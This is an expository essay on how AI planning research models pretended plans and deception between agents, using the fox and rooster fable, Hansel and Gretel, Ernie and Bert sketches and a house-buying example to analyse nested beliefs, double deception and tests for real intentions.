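# Pretended Plans and Real Plans: Modelling Deception Between Agents

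## What a pretended plan is

Ruth asks her husband Sam to help her carry a parcel home from a neighbour's house. There is no parcel, and Sam's friends are waiting at the neighbour's with a birthday cake.

The errand is a pretended plan, which is a plan that one party, P, wants another party, Q, to believe P has, but that P does not intend to carry out. This definition comes from Bruce (1979), *Analysis of Interacting Plans*. Bruce and Newman (1978), in *Interacting Plans*, called such plans "virtual plans". Bruce added that a virtual plan looks exactly like a real one except for the intention behind it, and that parts of it usually are real. Ruth does mean to walk to the neighbour's with Sam. The walk is a common step, an action that belongs both to the errand and to her real plan to get him to the party. Ruth is the deceiver here and Sam is the target, though neither term implies malice.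 The deceiver does not intend to carry out the pretended plan as a whole, but the target may see her sincerely carry out much of it.

Deceptions like this occur in confidence tricks, military feints, card games and fairy tales, and researchers in artificial intelligence, game theory and psychology have all tried to model them. Any such model needs an account of what it is to have a plan, because Ruth's errand has the same steps an honest errand would have.

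### Having a plan

In artificial intelligence, a plan starts from a goal, a state of the world that the planner wants to bring about. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) sets out the usual scheme. The planner has a model of the world, made up of the propositions it believes, and a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before anyone can do the action) and effects (what will hold afterwards). To build a plan, the planner picks an action whose effect is the goal. Any precondition of that action that does not yet hold becomes a new goal, and the planner looks for an action that would produce it. The plan is complete when its first action is one that somebody can do now.

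Ruth wants Sam to be in the neighbour's living room at seven. He could walk there, since he is at home and able to walk. But Cohen and Perrault give every action a further precondition, that the agent must want to do it, and Sam is comfortable on the sofa. Ruth therefore has to make him want to go, and to do that she has to say something to him.

Cohen and Perrault's main contribution was to treat talk as a planned action like any other. In one of their examples, a system's goal is to get John out of a room. The missing precondition is that John wants to leave, so the system plans a request. In their scheme, speech directly changes only the hearer's beliefs about the speaker. The hearer of a request comes to believe that the speaker wants the thing done, and the hearer of a statement comes to believe that the speaker believes it. The hearer doesn't automatically believe the statement too,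 because people can understand a statement and still reject it.

They added two intermediate steps, which they admitted were crude, to get from there to a hearer who is convinced or who wants to act. In the first version, a person wants to do something as soon as he knows that someone else wants him to do it. A revision adds that he must also believe he can. Most people also want a reason, such as a parcel too heavy for one person, so Ruth needs a whole errand rather than a bare request.

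None of this yet separates her errand from a real one. "Walk over, collect the parcel, carry it home" is the same sequence of actions whether or not she means it, and a planning program could print it out in either case. The difference has to lie in Ruth's state of mind. The computer scientist Martha Pollack supplied an account of plans that puts it there: *A Model Of Plan Inference* rests on an analysis of plans as mental phenomena. As Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, restate her definition, an agent has a plan to do something when it has four attitudes:

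- it believes that carrying out certain steps would amount to doing the thing (the steps are then a "recipe" for it);
- it believes that it can carry out each of the steps;
- it intends to carry out each of them;
- it intends to do the thing by carrying out those steps.

Ruth believes that walking over, picking up a parcel and carrying it back would count as fetching a parcel. She does not believe she can pick up this one. She intends to walk over but not to do the rest, and she does not intend to fetch anything. If the deception works, Sam thinks she has all four attitudes.

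Ruth's case is a little unusual because her pretended plan is impossible. If there were a parcel and she meant to leave it where it was, she would hold both beliefs and lack only the intentions, and the errand would be just as much a pretence. The definition depends on what the agent intends, regardless of whether the plan could have worked.

Intention here has to mean more than wanting. Cohen and Perrault used a single notion of wanting and did not distinguish between wishing, hoping, desiring and intending. That was reasonable for dialogues about buying a ticket, but an account of pretence needs the distinction. A man who tells his mother that he will visit at Easter, and would love to, but has already arranged to be abroad that week, has shown her a pretended plan even though he wishes it were real.

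A plan with gaps, however, may be sincere. Pollack's definition assumed that the agent has a complete recipe, and Grosz and Kraus revised it partly because people often don't have one. In their running example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together, and Kate has decided on mushroom puffs for the appetizer but hasn't chosen a recipe. Her plan is partial, and she will fill it in later. Someone who didn't intend to cook might be equally vague, so a missing step alone is poor evidence of pretence.

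### Beliefs about beliefs

Ruth has to keep track of more than her own intentions. She has to believe that Sam believes that she intends to fetch a parcel. A belief of this sort, about another agent's belief, is a nested belief, and Cohen and Perrault worked out how deep the nesting must go for some familiar situations. To disagree with someone I need two levels: what I believe, and what I believe the other person believes. A successful liar needs three. He believes some proposition, and he also believes that his hearer believes that he believes the opposite:

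A believes that B believes that A believes not-P.

If B comes to suspect the lie, B needs a fourth level, and the levels seem to have no necessary end. Bruce took nested beliefs from an earlier report by Cohen (1978) and treated them as what makes virtual plans possible. That seems right, because an agent that could represent other people's beliefs about the weather, but not their beliefs about its own intentions, could lie about the weather but could not set out to give a false impression of its plans.

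Sam thinks that he and Ruth are simply going to fetch a parcel and that both of them know it, and he does not experience this as nesting. He takes their belief about the errand to be mutual, which means that each of them holds it, thinks the other holds it, and thinks the other knows it is shared. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who wrote of mutual knowledge, illustrated the idea with two people dining across a table with a candle on it. Each sees the candle, sees the other facing it, and sees the other seeing this, so one could go on forever listing what each knows about what the other knows.

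Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, argued that the endless list misdescribes how people think. In ordinary dealings, he said, people assume that the other person shares what they know, without working through the levels, and they start thinking about separate minds when something goes wrong or somebody is being strategic. If he is right, the deceiver does most of the nested reasoning, because a good pretended plan gives its target no reason to do any.

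Newman studied *Sesame Street* sketches about two puppets, Ernie and Bert. In one of them, Bert has a cookie and will not share it. Ernie says that if the cookie were his, he would share it with Bert. When Bert doubts this, Ernie takes the cookie to demonstrate. He has Bert ask him for some, breaks it in two, hands over one half and walks off eating the other. Taken as a trick, the sketch contains a pretended plan (to show Bert how a generous person behaves) and a real one (to get half a cookie), and breaking the cookie is a step in both. Ernie never has to explain what a demonstration is, because Bert already knows and assumes that Ernie knows too. Shared knowledge of this kind often makes the deceiver's job easy. Newman observed that deception mimics cooperation, and so any description of deception has to begin with the cooperative activity it copies.

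When Sam concludes from Ruth's words that she is off to fetch a parcel, he is engaged in plan recognition, which is inferring someone's plan from what they say and do. Any person or program that does this is an observer, and the target of a pretended plan is usually one. Around the mid-1970s, language researchers, Bruce among the first, began to treat understanding an utterance as working out what the speaker was trying to achieve by it. The inference is feasible because people plan in similar ways. One of the planning principles that Cohen and Perrault list is that everyone expects everyone else to follow the same principles, which lets an observer reason back from an action to the goal it would serve.

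They also assumed that a speaker who is trying to communicate wants the hearer to recognise her plan and may help him do it. Ruth fits that description well, because she wants Sam to recognise a plan and makes it as easy for him as she can. Sam may reason correctly and still arrive at the wrong plan.

A pretended plan misrepresents what the deceiver intends, whereas a lie about a fact misrepresents the world. "There's a parcel next door" is a lie about a fact. It supports the pretended errand, but Ruth could have conveyed the errand without saying anything false, by putting on her coat and getting out the trolley. Cohen and Perrault make a similar distinction when they describe insincerity as falsely claiming to be in a psychological state, which in their model is either a belief or a want. Concealment is also different. If Ruth had organised the party in secret and said nothing, Sam would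 have been ignorant of her plan without believing in any other. Bruce likewise mentions concealing one's real plans separately from constructing a virtual one. Sam might also make an honest mistake. If he sees Ruth in her coat and decides that she is going to the shops, he has a false belief about her plan, but she never meant him to have it. *A Model Of Plan Inference* deals with honest discrepancies. In it, Pollack dropped the assumption that the observer and the person acting have the same beliefs about what actions will accomplish, because she wanted systems that could respond sensibly when someone asks a question that rests on a mistaken plan, with no deception involved.

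### From story grammars to interacting plans

The idea of a virtual plan came out of research on reading. Bruce worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and published through the Center for the Study of Reading at the University of Illinois. In the 1970s, psychologists' most popular account of how readers make sense of stories was the story grammar. In a story grammar, a story has parts in a regular order, much as a sentence does. A setting comes first, then episodes, each with an internal structure. Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folk tales is an early example.

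Bruce granted that such grammars capture real regularities. Researchers could use them to compare the tales of different cultures, or to describe how children's understanding develops. But he objected that they leave out the characters, whose goals and interactions produce the episodes. Other researchers had already begun to analyse stories through characters' goals and plans. Bruce thought this was an improvement, but still incomplete if each character is considered alone, because other people's actions help or hinder a plan. Characters can't see one another's plans directly, so they have to guess at them from what the others do. A character who realises that the others are guessing too can act to steer their guesses.

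Bruce and Newman applied their analysis to a small portion of "Hansel and Gretel", which shows why this matters. In the Grimms' telling, the parents mean to abandon the children in the forest. They tell the children that the whole family is going to fetch wood, and later that they will come back for them when the chopping is done. Hansel has overheard the real plan. He walks along quietly, dropping pebbles to mark the way home, and when his father asks why he keeps stopping, he says he is looking at his white cat on the roof.

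A story grammar can label the pebbles as an attempt to solve a problem, and an analysis of Hansel's goals can add that he wants to get home and needs a trail. Explaining the cat also requires considering what the father believes. If he learned what the pebbles were for, he could stop Hansel from using them, and he would also learn that the children knew about the plan to abandon them. So Hansel has to appear to be a boy on a wood-gathering trip who is fond of his cat. An analysis that treats each character separately cannot represent how the parents' pretended plan and Hansel's pretence respond to each other.

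Bruce and Newman devised a notation for this, with a separate space for each character's beliefs, and hoped it would also apply to conversation and to human activity generally. In *A Social Interaction Model of Reading*, Bruce (1981) later called it a "rather rash assumption" that the tools for real social interaction would also work for characters in a tale. An author decides what characters do. For example, Hansel stops and turns round every time he drops a pebble, which a real child would probably not have needed to do. Bruce and Newman supposed that the author wanted him to stop because it draws attention to the pebbles and provides a chance to show that his parents don't know what he is doing.

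A storyteller lets the reader see both the real plan and the pretended one, whereas an actual deceiver tries to prevent anyone from seeing both. Stories are good material for working out what a pretended plan consists of, because the reader can compare the two plans. But they are much weaker evidence about how people hide their plans in real life, or how often they succeed.

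## Writing down both plans: the fox and the rooster

A dog and a rooster go into the woods and stop for the night, the rooster in the top of a tree and the dog inside its hollow trunk. In the morning the rooster crows. A fox hears him, decides to eat him for breakfast, and realises he must first get him down. So the fox praises the rooster's singing and invites him home for breakfast. The rooster says he will come if his friend may come too, and tells the fox to wake the friend, who is asleep in the hollow tree. Thinking he will have two roosters to eat, the fox puts his head into the trunk, and the dog jumps out and catches him by the nose.

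The story comes from a 1918 American school reader. Bruce used it in *Analysis of Interacting Plans* (1979) to show how to write down a deception. He concentrated on the part between the fox's decision to eat the rooster and the fox's delight at the prospect of a second rooster. Throughout, the animals talk about having breakfast together, which neither of them intends to do.

A reader can repeat the analysis on other material by writing out the activity as it would go if everybody meant it, marking the acts that the deceiver really intends, and then laying his real plan over the pretended one. The reader then does the same for the other party, who may also be pretending.

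### The breakfast as it would go if it were real

The analysis starts with the cooperative activity that the fox is copying. An honest invitation from a fox to a guest who lives in a tree would go like this:

1. The fox invites the guest.
2. The guest accepts.
3. The guest leaves the tree.
4. The fox and the guest go to the fox's house.
5. They eat breakfast.

Bruce draws each act as a box, with the fox's acts on the left of a dashed line and the guest's on the right. He leaves the guest's name blank because any character could fill the role. The pattern is so familiar that a single question from the fox brings all of it to the rooster's mind, including who does what and how hosts and guests behave. The fox doesn't need to explain that accepting the invitation involves coming down.

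Bruce calls this kind of activity a social episode, meaning one in which both parties have chosen to keep up a role. A party's role consists of the actions he expects to perform and believes the other expects of him, along with the intentions the other could reasonably infer from those actions, assuming that the two are cooperating. The fox exploits this assumption. If he were cooperating, the rooster would be right to infer from his invitation that he intended to serve breakfast.

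An episode usually begins when someone proposes it by saying "Let's do ..." or something equivalent. If the proposal works, the hearer forms an intention to keep the episode going. That intention and the speaker's matching one create the episode and a set of shared beliefs, including the belief that the opening remark was a proposal to do the thing together.

The diagrams place all of this inside a belief space, a set of beliefs one character holds. Each diagram shows one character's view, so a story about two characters needs two diagrams. A character's belief space may contain a mutual belief space, which holds all the beliefs he thinks, perhaps wrongly, the other character shares with him. When nobody is deceiving anybody, the whole story fits into the mutual belief space and the two diagrams agree, so an analyst can ignore private beliefs.

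Even the acts in the boxes are described as one character sees them. When the fox imagines the rooster leaving the tree, he thinks of it as the rooster coming within reach, but he hopes the rooster will think of it as setting off for breakfast.

### The fox's two plans

The fox doesn't intend to take the rooster home or serve him anything, but he does intend the rooster to leave the tree. Bruce uses dashed lines for acts that belong only to the pretended plan, and solid lines only for "leave tree" and its result, that the rooster is with the fox. Leaving the tree is the common step, shared by both plans, and Bruce says the fox constructed the pretended plan around it to make it look less dangerous than it is. It is also the point of departure, after which carrying out the real plan no longer fits the pretended one.

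The invitation is harder to classify. Bruce draws it with a dashed line, as an act that the fox does not intend, yet the fox does say the words. It helps to treat saying the words and inviting the rooster as separate acts. Both animals know that the fox has spoken, and Bruce counts such knowledge among the beliefs they truly share, but the fox is only pretending to invite. When analysing a case with a lot of talk, it would help to list what people say separately from what they claim to be doing by saying it.

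To lay the real plan over the pretended one, the analyst needs to represent intentions as well as acts. The diagrams show states of affairs as ovals. One oval inside another represents somebody's mental state, and a letter shows which kind: B for believing that the inner state holds, A for intending to achieve it, and M for intending to maintain it. The ovals can nest further, as when the fox intends to achieve a state in which the rooster intends to maintain his part in the breakfast.

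*Children's Understanding of Strategic Interaction* (Newman, 1981) revises the notation that Newman and Bruce first published in 1978 and explains the difference between the two kinds of intention. An intention to achieve something is satisfied as soon as the thing happens, while an intention to maintain something is satisfied only at the end of the intended period. Until then, the character has to drop or change any planned action that would upset what he is trying to maintain. The notation has no symbol for wanting because Newman thinks a want matters to an analysis of plans only once it has become an intention.

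Labelled arrows connect the boxes and ovals:

- "Specifies" runs from a general intention to a more specific one that serves it.
- "By Means Of" runs from an intention to the act that carries it out.
- "Has Effect" runs from an act to its outcome.
- "Produces" runs from one state to another that follows from it without anybody doing anything more.

With these, the upper part of the fox's two plans looks like this, where each arrow means "specifies":

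- **Real:** have the rooster for breakfast → have the rooster near → get the rooster to want to eat with the fox.
- **Pretended:** have breakfast with the rooster → get the rooster to want to eat with the fox.

The two plans start from different intentions but arrive at the same one, and most of what the fox does after that serves both. He needs the rooster to believe that he is friendly, so he admires the rooster's singing, as a friendly host might. He needs the rooster to take the role of guest, so he offers an invitation. An onlooker who saw only these actions could not tell which intention the fox had started from. A ten-year-old who discussed the story with the researchers said, "He's going to be the breakfast!", which captures the difference between the two plans.

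One of the fox's intentions cannot serve both plans. A sincere host intends to maintain his role in the episode, but Bruce notes that the fox can only pretend to intend this. Newman's definition explains why. The fox can sincerely intend to achieve the rooster's trust and descent, since both are complete before the plans diverge. But a host's role lasts until the end of the meal, and the fox means to drop it as soon as the rooster is within reach. This suggests that the difference between the two plans can be found in other cases by asking what each plan requires the deceiver to keep up, and for how long.

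Newman adds a relation, "Has Side Effect", for a result that is neither the goal of the act nor a precondition of anything else in the plan. He remarks that in a deceptive plan, a side effect in one belief space may be what a character intends in another. If the breakfast were genuine, coming down would still put the rooster within reach of the fox's teeth, but only as a side effect. In the real plan, everything else the fox does is meant to put him there.

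### Asking for more than you want

Bruce states the fox's method as a general persuasion strategy. To get someone to do A, the persuader first convinces them that he is friendly. He then asks them to do either A itself or B, where A is a part of B.

Under the pretended plan, the fox wants the rooster to eat breakfast with him (A) and asks for this directly. Under the real plan, he wants the rooster to leave the tree (A) and gets him to do so by asking him to breakfast (B). "Will you come to my house for breakfast?" is a direct request under the pretended plan and an indirect request under the real one, so the wording doesn't reveal the real plan.

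Asking for B helps because asking for A alone would look odd. If a fox says "Please come down from that tree", a rooster will want to know why. Breakfast gives him a reason to come down, and coming down is such a minor part of the breakfast plan that the fox never mentions it. Ruth's errand works the same way.

The strategy is deceptive if the speaker doesn't intend B, but it needn't be. Someone who thinks a colleague should get away from his desk may ask him out to lunch, and if they then have lunch, there has been no pretence. The instruction to convince the other person that you are friendly is also neutral, because some people who follow it are friendly.

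Bruce's rule doesn't explain how to find a suitable B. He acknowledges that his diagrams show the finished plan and only sketch the planning that led to it. He writes that the fox's intention to make the rooster want to eat with him "conveniently happens to be" one that the pretended plan also calls for. It is convenient because the fox chose the pretended plan to make it so, but the diagram doesn't show that choice. The fox needed an activity that includes leaving the tree, that a rooster would welcome, and that a fox could propose without sounding absurd. A singing lesson might have worked just as well. Newman also acknowledges that arrows such as "specifies" in the revised notation summarise a relationship without explaining how a character chooses one intention over another. This matters little for analysing a story, because the author has already made those choices, but anyone who wants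 a program to construct pretended plans will have to add a way to search for suitable ones.

### The rooster plays along

The rooster does not want to be eaten, and he probably doesn't want to have breakfast with the fox either. He could refuse, but Bruce assumes he foresees that the fox would then go away and think of another trick. To get rid of the fox for good, the rooster has to let the fox think that this trick is working.

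The rooster needs the fox to change his plan, but he can't suggest changing the plan to eat him, because he isn't supposed to know about it. They can only discuss the breakfast. So the rooster needs to make a request that any breakfast guest might make and that will also wreck the fox's real plan, such as asking to bring a friend.

In Bruce's diagram, the rooster's plan consists of intentions to create intentions in the fox. The rooster wants the fox to want to eat the friend, and therefore to want to try the breakfast invitation on him too. The fox will think this worth doing only if he believes that the rooster is gullible and that the friend is just as gullible. The plan also depends on the two animals having different beliefs about who the friend is, because the fox mustn't find out that he is a dog. The rooster presumably believes that foxes know dogs to be their enemies, so he says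 only "my friend", and the greedy fox assumes that this is another rooster.

The rooster deceives the fox mainly through one remark: "Yes, thank you, I will come, if my friend may come, too." His acceptance confirms to the fox that the fox's own deception is succeeding, and the condition changes where the fox will go next. The condition probably also makes the acceptance more convincing, because someone arranging to bring a friend sounds as though he means to go.

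The rooster's only false statement is "I will come", which is about his own intentions. He does have a friend, the friend is asleep in the hollow tree, and the fox would have to wake him. An observer who checked these claims about the world would find nothing wrong with them.

Adding the rooster's friend makes the sequence of acts longer, and Bruce numbers the acts in order of time. The fox expects the first six to happen, but the rooster expects only the first five. (The count evidently includes things they say to each other.) The sixth is presumably the rooster leaving the tree, which the fox is waiting for. That step is common to both the fox's real and pretended plans, but for the rooster it belongs only to the pretended plan. The rooster's own common step is the fox going to the hollow trunk to invite the friend, which a real breakfast for three would also require.

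Bruce calls what the rooster does double deception, which means pretending to be deceived by someone else's pretended plan. Sam would be doing it too if he had found the receipt for the birthday cake that morning and still gone next door with Ruth, complaining about the weight of the parcel. Bruce distinguishes this from parallel deception, in which each party presents a pretended plan to the other. His example is O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi", where a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, and the husband sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Neither knows what the other is doing, so neither can be pretending to be deceived.

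Bruce leaves the dog out of the analysis because he is hard to represent in the notation. He suggests that the dog doesn't know what is going on and bites the fox only because the fox woke him. The omission doesn't matter in this story, where a trap could have served the same purpose as the dog. But if the rooster and the dog had agreed on the ambush beforehand, the analysis would need the dog's beliefs about the rooster's plan, the rooster's beliefs about the dog's, and the fox's beliefs about both of them. Bruce concedes that the notation does not easily show interactions among three or more parties. This seriously limits its use for analysing confidence tricks, since many of them rely on an accomplice who pretends to be a stranger.

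### Who believes what

Bruce argues that much of the story's structure lies in how the belief spaces are arranged, and readers can follow it without the detailed boxes and ovals. In his shorthand, FB is what the fox believes and RB is what the rooster believes. The letters are read from left to right, so RBFB is what the rooster believes the fox believes. A plan counts as one of its owner's beliefs, so the analyst can ask which of these spaces contain each plan.

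| Whose real plan | Belief space | In words | Does it contain the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox's (eat the rooster) | FB | What the fox believes | Yes. The fox knows what he intends. |
| The fox's | RBFB | What the rooster believes that the fox believes | Yes. The rooster has seen through him. |
| The fox's | FBRBFB | What the fox believes that the rooster believes that the fox believes | No. The fox thinks that the rooster suspects nothing. |
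| The fox's | RBFBRBFB | What the rooster believes that the fox believes that the rooster believes that the fox believes | No. The rooster knows that the fox thinks his secret is safe. |
| The rooster's (send the fox to the dog) | RB | What the rooster believes | Yes. The rooster knows what he intends. |
| The rooster's | FBRB | What the fox believes that the rooster believes | No. The fox has no idea that the rooster has a plan of his own. |

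The rooster's behaviour makes no sense without RBFBRBFB. He plays the fool because he thinks the fox still believes the plan is secret. If he believed the fox knew he had discovered the plan, he would have no reason to play the fool, because he would expect the fox to see through the act. If the fox's deception had worked, RBFB would not contain the fox's plan, and the rooster would have no reason to think about the longer strings.

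Bruce explains the absence of the fox's plan from RBFBRBFB by saying that the rooster believes that the fox believes that the rooster does not know the plan. Strictly, this claims more than the plan's absence. Bruce passes over the difference, which matters for modelling. A belief space may lack a plan because its owner has considered the plan and rejected it, or because he has never thought of it. A rooster who had never thought about what the fox believes about him would also lack the plan at that level, but he would not be practising double deception.

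The same distinction separates concealment from pretence. In the shorthand, FBRBFB lacks a plan that the fox merely conceals but contains one that the fox pretends to have. Here it contains the breakfast, with the fox as a sincere host, while FB contains the plan to eat the rooster. A table of this kind for another case should therefore include the pretended plan, because a table that records only where the real plans are would look the same for a fox who hid in the bushes and kept quiet.

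Bruce also draws the rooster's belief space as a map. In the middle are the beliefs that the two animals truly share, such as that both are present and that each has said certain things. Next to these are the two pretended plans, the fox's and the rooster's own. The fox's real plan, as the rooster understands it, is at one edge, and the rooster's real plan is at the other. The fox's map would be simpler, with no area for a pretended plan of the rooster's, because the fox thinks the rooster's acceptance is genuine.

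The table is correct only between the rooster's answer and the dog's bite. When the fox has just made his invitation, he doesn't yet know whether the rooster trusts him. Once the dog has him by the nose, he may well work out what the rooster was planning, and FBRB would then contain the rooster's plan. Bruce admits that changing beliefs are a difficulty. An analyst can sometimes assume that the important beliefs stay the same, or choose a single moment, such as the one just before the climax. Otherwise he needs a separate set of diagrams for every point in time, which becomes cumbersome. Newman's revised notation tags acts and states as past, current or future, which gives some idea of the order of events, but each diagram still shows only one moment. That is enough for a conversation in which two animals speak twice each. But if a deception lasted for months, and the target grew suspicious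 and calmed down again, an analyst would mostly want to know about those changes.

### The dumb rooster

So far the analysis has assumed that the rooster knows what he is doing. Bruce reports that many readers, especially very young ones, instead see him as a fool who survives by chance. One ten-year-old insisted, "Roosters are dumb animals! They have pointed heads." She thought the rooster was pleased to be invited and wanted his friend to come along. Bruce imagines that in her version the rooster might scold the dog afterwards for biting such a nice fox.

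Bruce traces the disagreement to a single critical belief, a belief on which a reader's whole interpretation depends. Here, the reader believes that the rooster knows foxes like to eat roosters and uses this knowledge in forming his plan. A reader who lacks that belief gets a different table. RBFB no longer contains the fox's plan, because the rooster thinks the fox is offering him breakfast. RB no longer contains a secret plan, because the rooster means to go. The map of the rooster's beliefs shrinks to its middle area, which contains a host, a guest and an expected meal. The reader now sees luck instead of a double deception, although the events of the story are the same. Bruce points out that a story grammar would assign both readings the same tree.

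The wording of the story does not show whether the rooster means to trick the fox. The author gives the fox's private thoughts three times, so the reader can be sure what he intends, but never gives the rooster's. Everything the rooster says could come from a simpleton. He calls the dog his friend, but that would be natural because the two had been travelling together. He tells the fox to wake the dog, but the dog was asleep and would otherwise have missed breakfast.

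Most adults probably choose a reading based on their knowledge that foxes kill poultry and their assumption that a rooster in a fable would know this. Bruce's evidence from children fits that explanation. He and his colleagues recorded children's responses as they read the story, and found that their experience with other fables about foxes affected how they interpreted this one. He also suggests that cultural differences could change a reader's critical beliefs. He doesn't say how many children took each view, or at what ages, so his evidence shows that both readings occur but gives little indication of how common they are.

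The critical belief has two parts, and a reader might accept only the first. The rooster could know that foxes eat roosters and still conclude, after the fox praised his singing, that this fox was an exception. He would then be vain, and the dog's bite would again be luck. Bruce allows for such alternatives. Each diagram represents one interpretation, every rival interpretation needs a complete set of its own, and an analyst can never be sure that another critical belief would not lead to yet another interpretation. The notation therefore lets an analyst state exactly what an interpretation claims and find the belief on which two interpretations differ, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

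Newman studied the same kind of disagreement more systematically, using three sketches about Ernie and Bert, including the one with the cookie. He interviewed elementary school children and college-age subjects, and classified their answers by the extent to which the subjects saw Ernie as having plans that contradicted Bert's beliefs. He expected the younger subjects to have trouble, because seeing a large discrepancy between two characters' perspectives requires keeping them separate. He found differences between the age groups that corresponded to how complex an understanding each answer required.

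Newman's coding manual distinguishes several positions between missing a trick and understanding it. Ernie says he is just going to demonstrate how he would share. A subject might call this a lie because Ernie wanted some of the cookie, because Bert expected to get the whole cookie back, or because Ernie was leading Bert to expect that. The manual also has a category for subjects who call the remark literally true but think Ernie knows it implies something false.

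For a later question, the coders had to distinguish between Ernie confusing Bert and Ernie trying to confuse him. If a child answered "yes" when asked whether Ernie was trying to confuse Bert, and gave no other sign of what she thought Ernie intended, the coders had to mark the answer as unclear. A "yes" when asked whether the rooster tricked the fox would be just as hard to interpret, since a child who thought roosters were dumb could still have noticed that the fox ended up with a dog on his nose.

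## Deciding whether a plan is pretended or real

Bruce gives two different descriptions of a virtual plan. In the introduction to *Analysis of Interacting Plans*, he says that P does not intend to carry the plan out. A few pages later, he says that P wants Q to believe the plan while P "does not believe it". Both descriptions fit the fox, so Bruce doesn't need to choose between them. But an agent can meet one criterion and not the other, so anyone who wants a program to label plans as real or pretended has to decide which to use.

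It's unclear what believing a plan means. Bruce treats plans as their owners' beliefs, so he may mean only that P doesn't believe he has this plan. The two criteria would then nearly coincide, since people usually know what they intend. But "believe" could also mean that P expects the plan to happen, and people can expect things they don't intend.

Suppose Martin stands for chair of a residents' association to get publicity for his café. He tells everyone that he will serve the full three years, though he means to lose. Then the other candidates do badly, and he realises that he is going to win and will be too embarrassed to resign. He now expects to serve but still doesn't intend to. His rival Joan also promises three years and intends to serve them, but she is in poor health and privately doubts that she will finish.

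The intention criterion classes Martin's plan to serve as pretended and Joan's as real. If believing a plan means expecting it to happen, the belief criterion does the opposite. The intention criterion gives the better answer here. Joan may owe the voters some openness about her health, but she has told them the truth about her plan.

On a third reading, a plan is pretended if P doesn't believe it would work. This criterion is no better, because people sincerely hold plans that can't work, as *A Model Of Plan Inference* allows. For example, someone who asks which bus goes to a station that closed last year has a real plan to catch a train there.

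That leaves two parts to the definition: P wants Q to believe that P has the plan, and P does not intend to carry it out. The case of open make-believe below shows that both are needed.

### Labelling the steps and the whole

Clara wants to buy a house on Mill Lane, but the seller won't lower his price. She goes to see another house, on Church Road, and makes sure the Mill Lane seller hears about it. She doesn't intend to buy the Church Road house, but she wants him to think she is about to, so that he will accept less for his own.

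| Step in buying the Church Road house | Does Clara intend to do it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| View the house | Yes | The Mill Lane seller has to hear that she went. |
| Ask a bank how much it would lend her | Yes | She needs to know this for Mill Lane too. |
| Make an offer that doesn't bind her | Yes | News of an offer will worry the seller more than news of a viewing. |
| Sign the contract | No | She would then have to buy the house. |
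| Pay and move in | No | She wants to live on Mill Lane. |

She intends three of the five steps. If a model applied a single label to every step, "pretended" would wrongly imply that she won't turn up for the viewing, and "real" that she will sign. The model therefore needs a separate label for each step, just as Bruce needed a solid line for the fox's one common step among the dashed ones.

Knowing which steps are pretended doesn't settle whether the whole plan is, however. Bruce says that "the plan as a whole, or critical parts of it" are not real, but doesn't say which parts are critical. A reasonable rule would be that a step is critical if the plan can't reach its supposed goal without it. Signing the contract is critical to buying a house. If Clara also tells the Church Road owner that she will keep his rose bushes, when she would in fact dig them up, that is a small untruth about one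 step, which someone who really meant to buy the house might also tell.

A plan can also be pretended when its owner intends every step. A man might join an evening class in Italian to be near another student. He tells her that he wants to learn the language, attends every lesson, does the homework and sits the exam. Checking whether he intends each step would not reveal the pretence. But in Pollack's account, as Grosz and Kraus restate it, having a plan includes intending to achieve the goal by carrying out the steps. He doesn't intend to learn Italian, though he may learn some as a side effect.

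A model should record, for each step, whether the agent intends it and which goal it serves, and separately record whether the agent intends the goal that the target attributes to the agent. Bruce's notation can represent this with tags that mark an act or a state as real or hypothetical, and arrows that connect each intention to the more general one behind it.

### Four tests

An analyst drawing a diagram can simply decide that the fox doesn't intend to serve breakfast. A programmer can add a field called "intended" to a planning program and set it to yes or no, but the field means something only if it changes what the program does.

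The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory identifies an intention by its role in an agent's later reasoning and conduct. Someone who intends to do something has decided, at least for now, to do it. She then has to work out how, rules out conflicting options, and doesn't reconsider the decision without a reason. Wanting to do something has none of these consequences. A person can want to spend the same evening at the opera and at home in bed, but she can't sensibly intend both.

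Bratman's best-known illustration concerns two wartime pilots. One plans to bomb a school, because killing the children there will terrorise the enemy. The other plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He wants only to destroy the factory and regards the deaths as a terrible consequence. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only the first intends it. If the children left before the raid, he would have to rethink his plan, while the second pilot could go ahead as before.

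Grosz and Kraus include similar requirements in their specification for agents that plan together. Their agents start with partial plans and fill them in. Before adopting a new intention, an agent has to determine whether it is compatible with its existing commitments. If its beliefs turn out to be wrong, or the world changes, it may have to revise the plan. These requirements suggest four questions about the steps that would come after the point of departure:

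- Does the agent work out means for them?
- Does it keep its other plans consistent with them?
- Does it look for another way when something blocks them?
- Does it carry on once the target has done what the agent wanted?

The last question applies the idea that intentions persist. A lower price on Mill Lane doesn't satisfy an intention to buy a house on Church Road.

An honest buyer who had made an offer would start to wonder how long the drive to work takes, whether the bank would lend on a house that old, and where the piano would go. Clara makes only the preparations that other people might hear about. She asks the estate agent about the boiler, because he may mention her interest to others, but she never considers where the piano would go.

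Honest people also leave gaps in their plans. In another of Grosz and Kraus's examples, Kate buys a bicycle that comes in a box with assembly instructions. She doesn't know how to put it together, but she knows where to look. Their agents can also hand a step to someone else, as when Kate pays someone to change the oil in her car. A buyer who leaves the paperwork to a solicitor has therefore provided for it. It makes sense to check whether the agent has some way to get the means by the time it needs them, even if that is only a telephone number.

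Clara's other plans are also evidence of which purchase she intends. She has set aside her only deposit for Mill Lane and arranged for a builder to measure the kitchen there. If she also intended to buy on Church Road, the two purchases would conflict and she would have to give one up. She notices no conflict because she only ever meant to make one purchase. This difference would be easy to see in a planning program, which would check real commitments against each other and leave out the pretended steps. The program would have to include the common steps because they take real time and money. For example, Clara can't view a house on Saturday morning and also be at her sister's.

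An undecided buyer can also keep both houses as options without yet intending to buy a particular one. If she tells the Mill Lane seller that she has chosen Church Road, she is pretending to have made a decision, which is a different pretence from Clara's.

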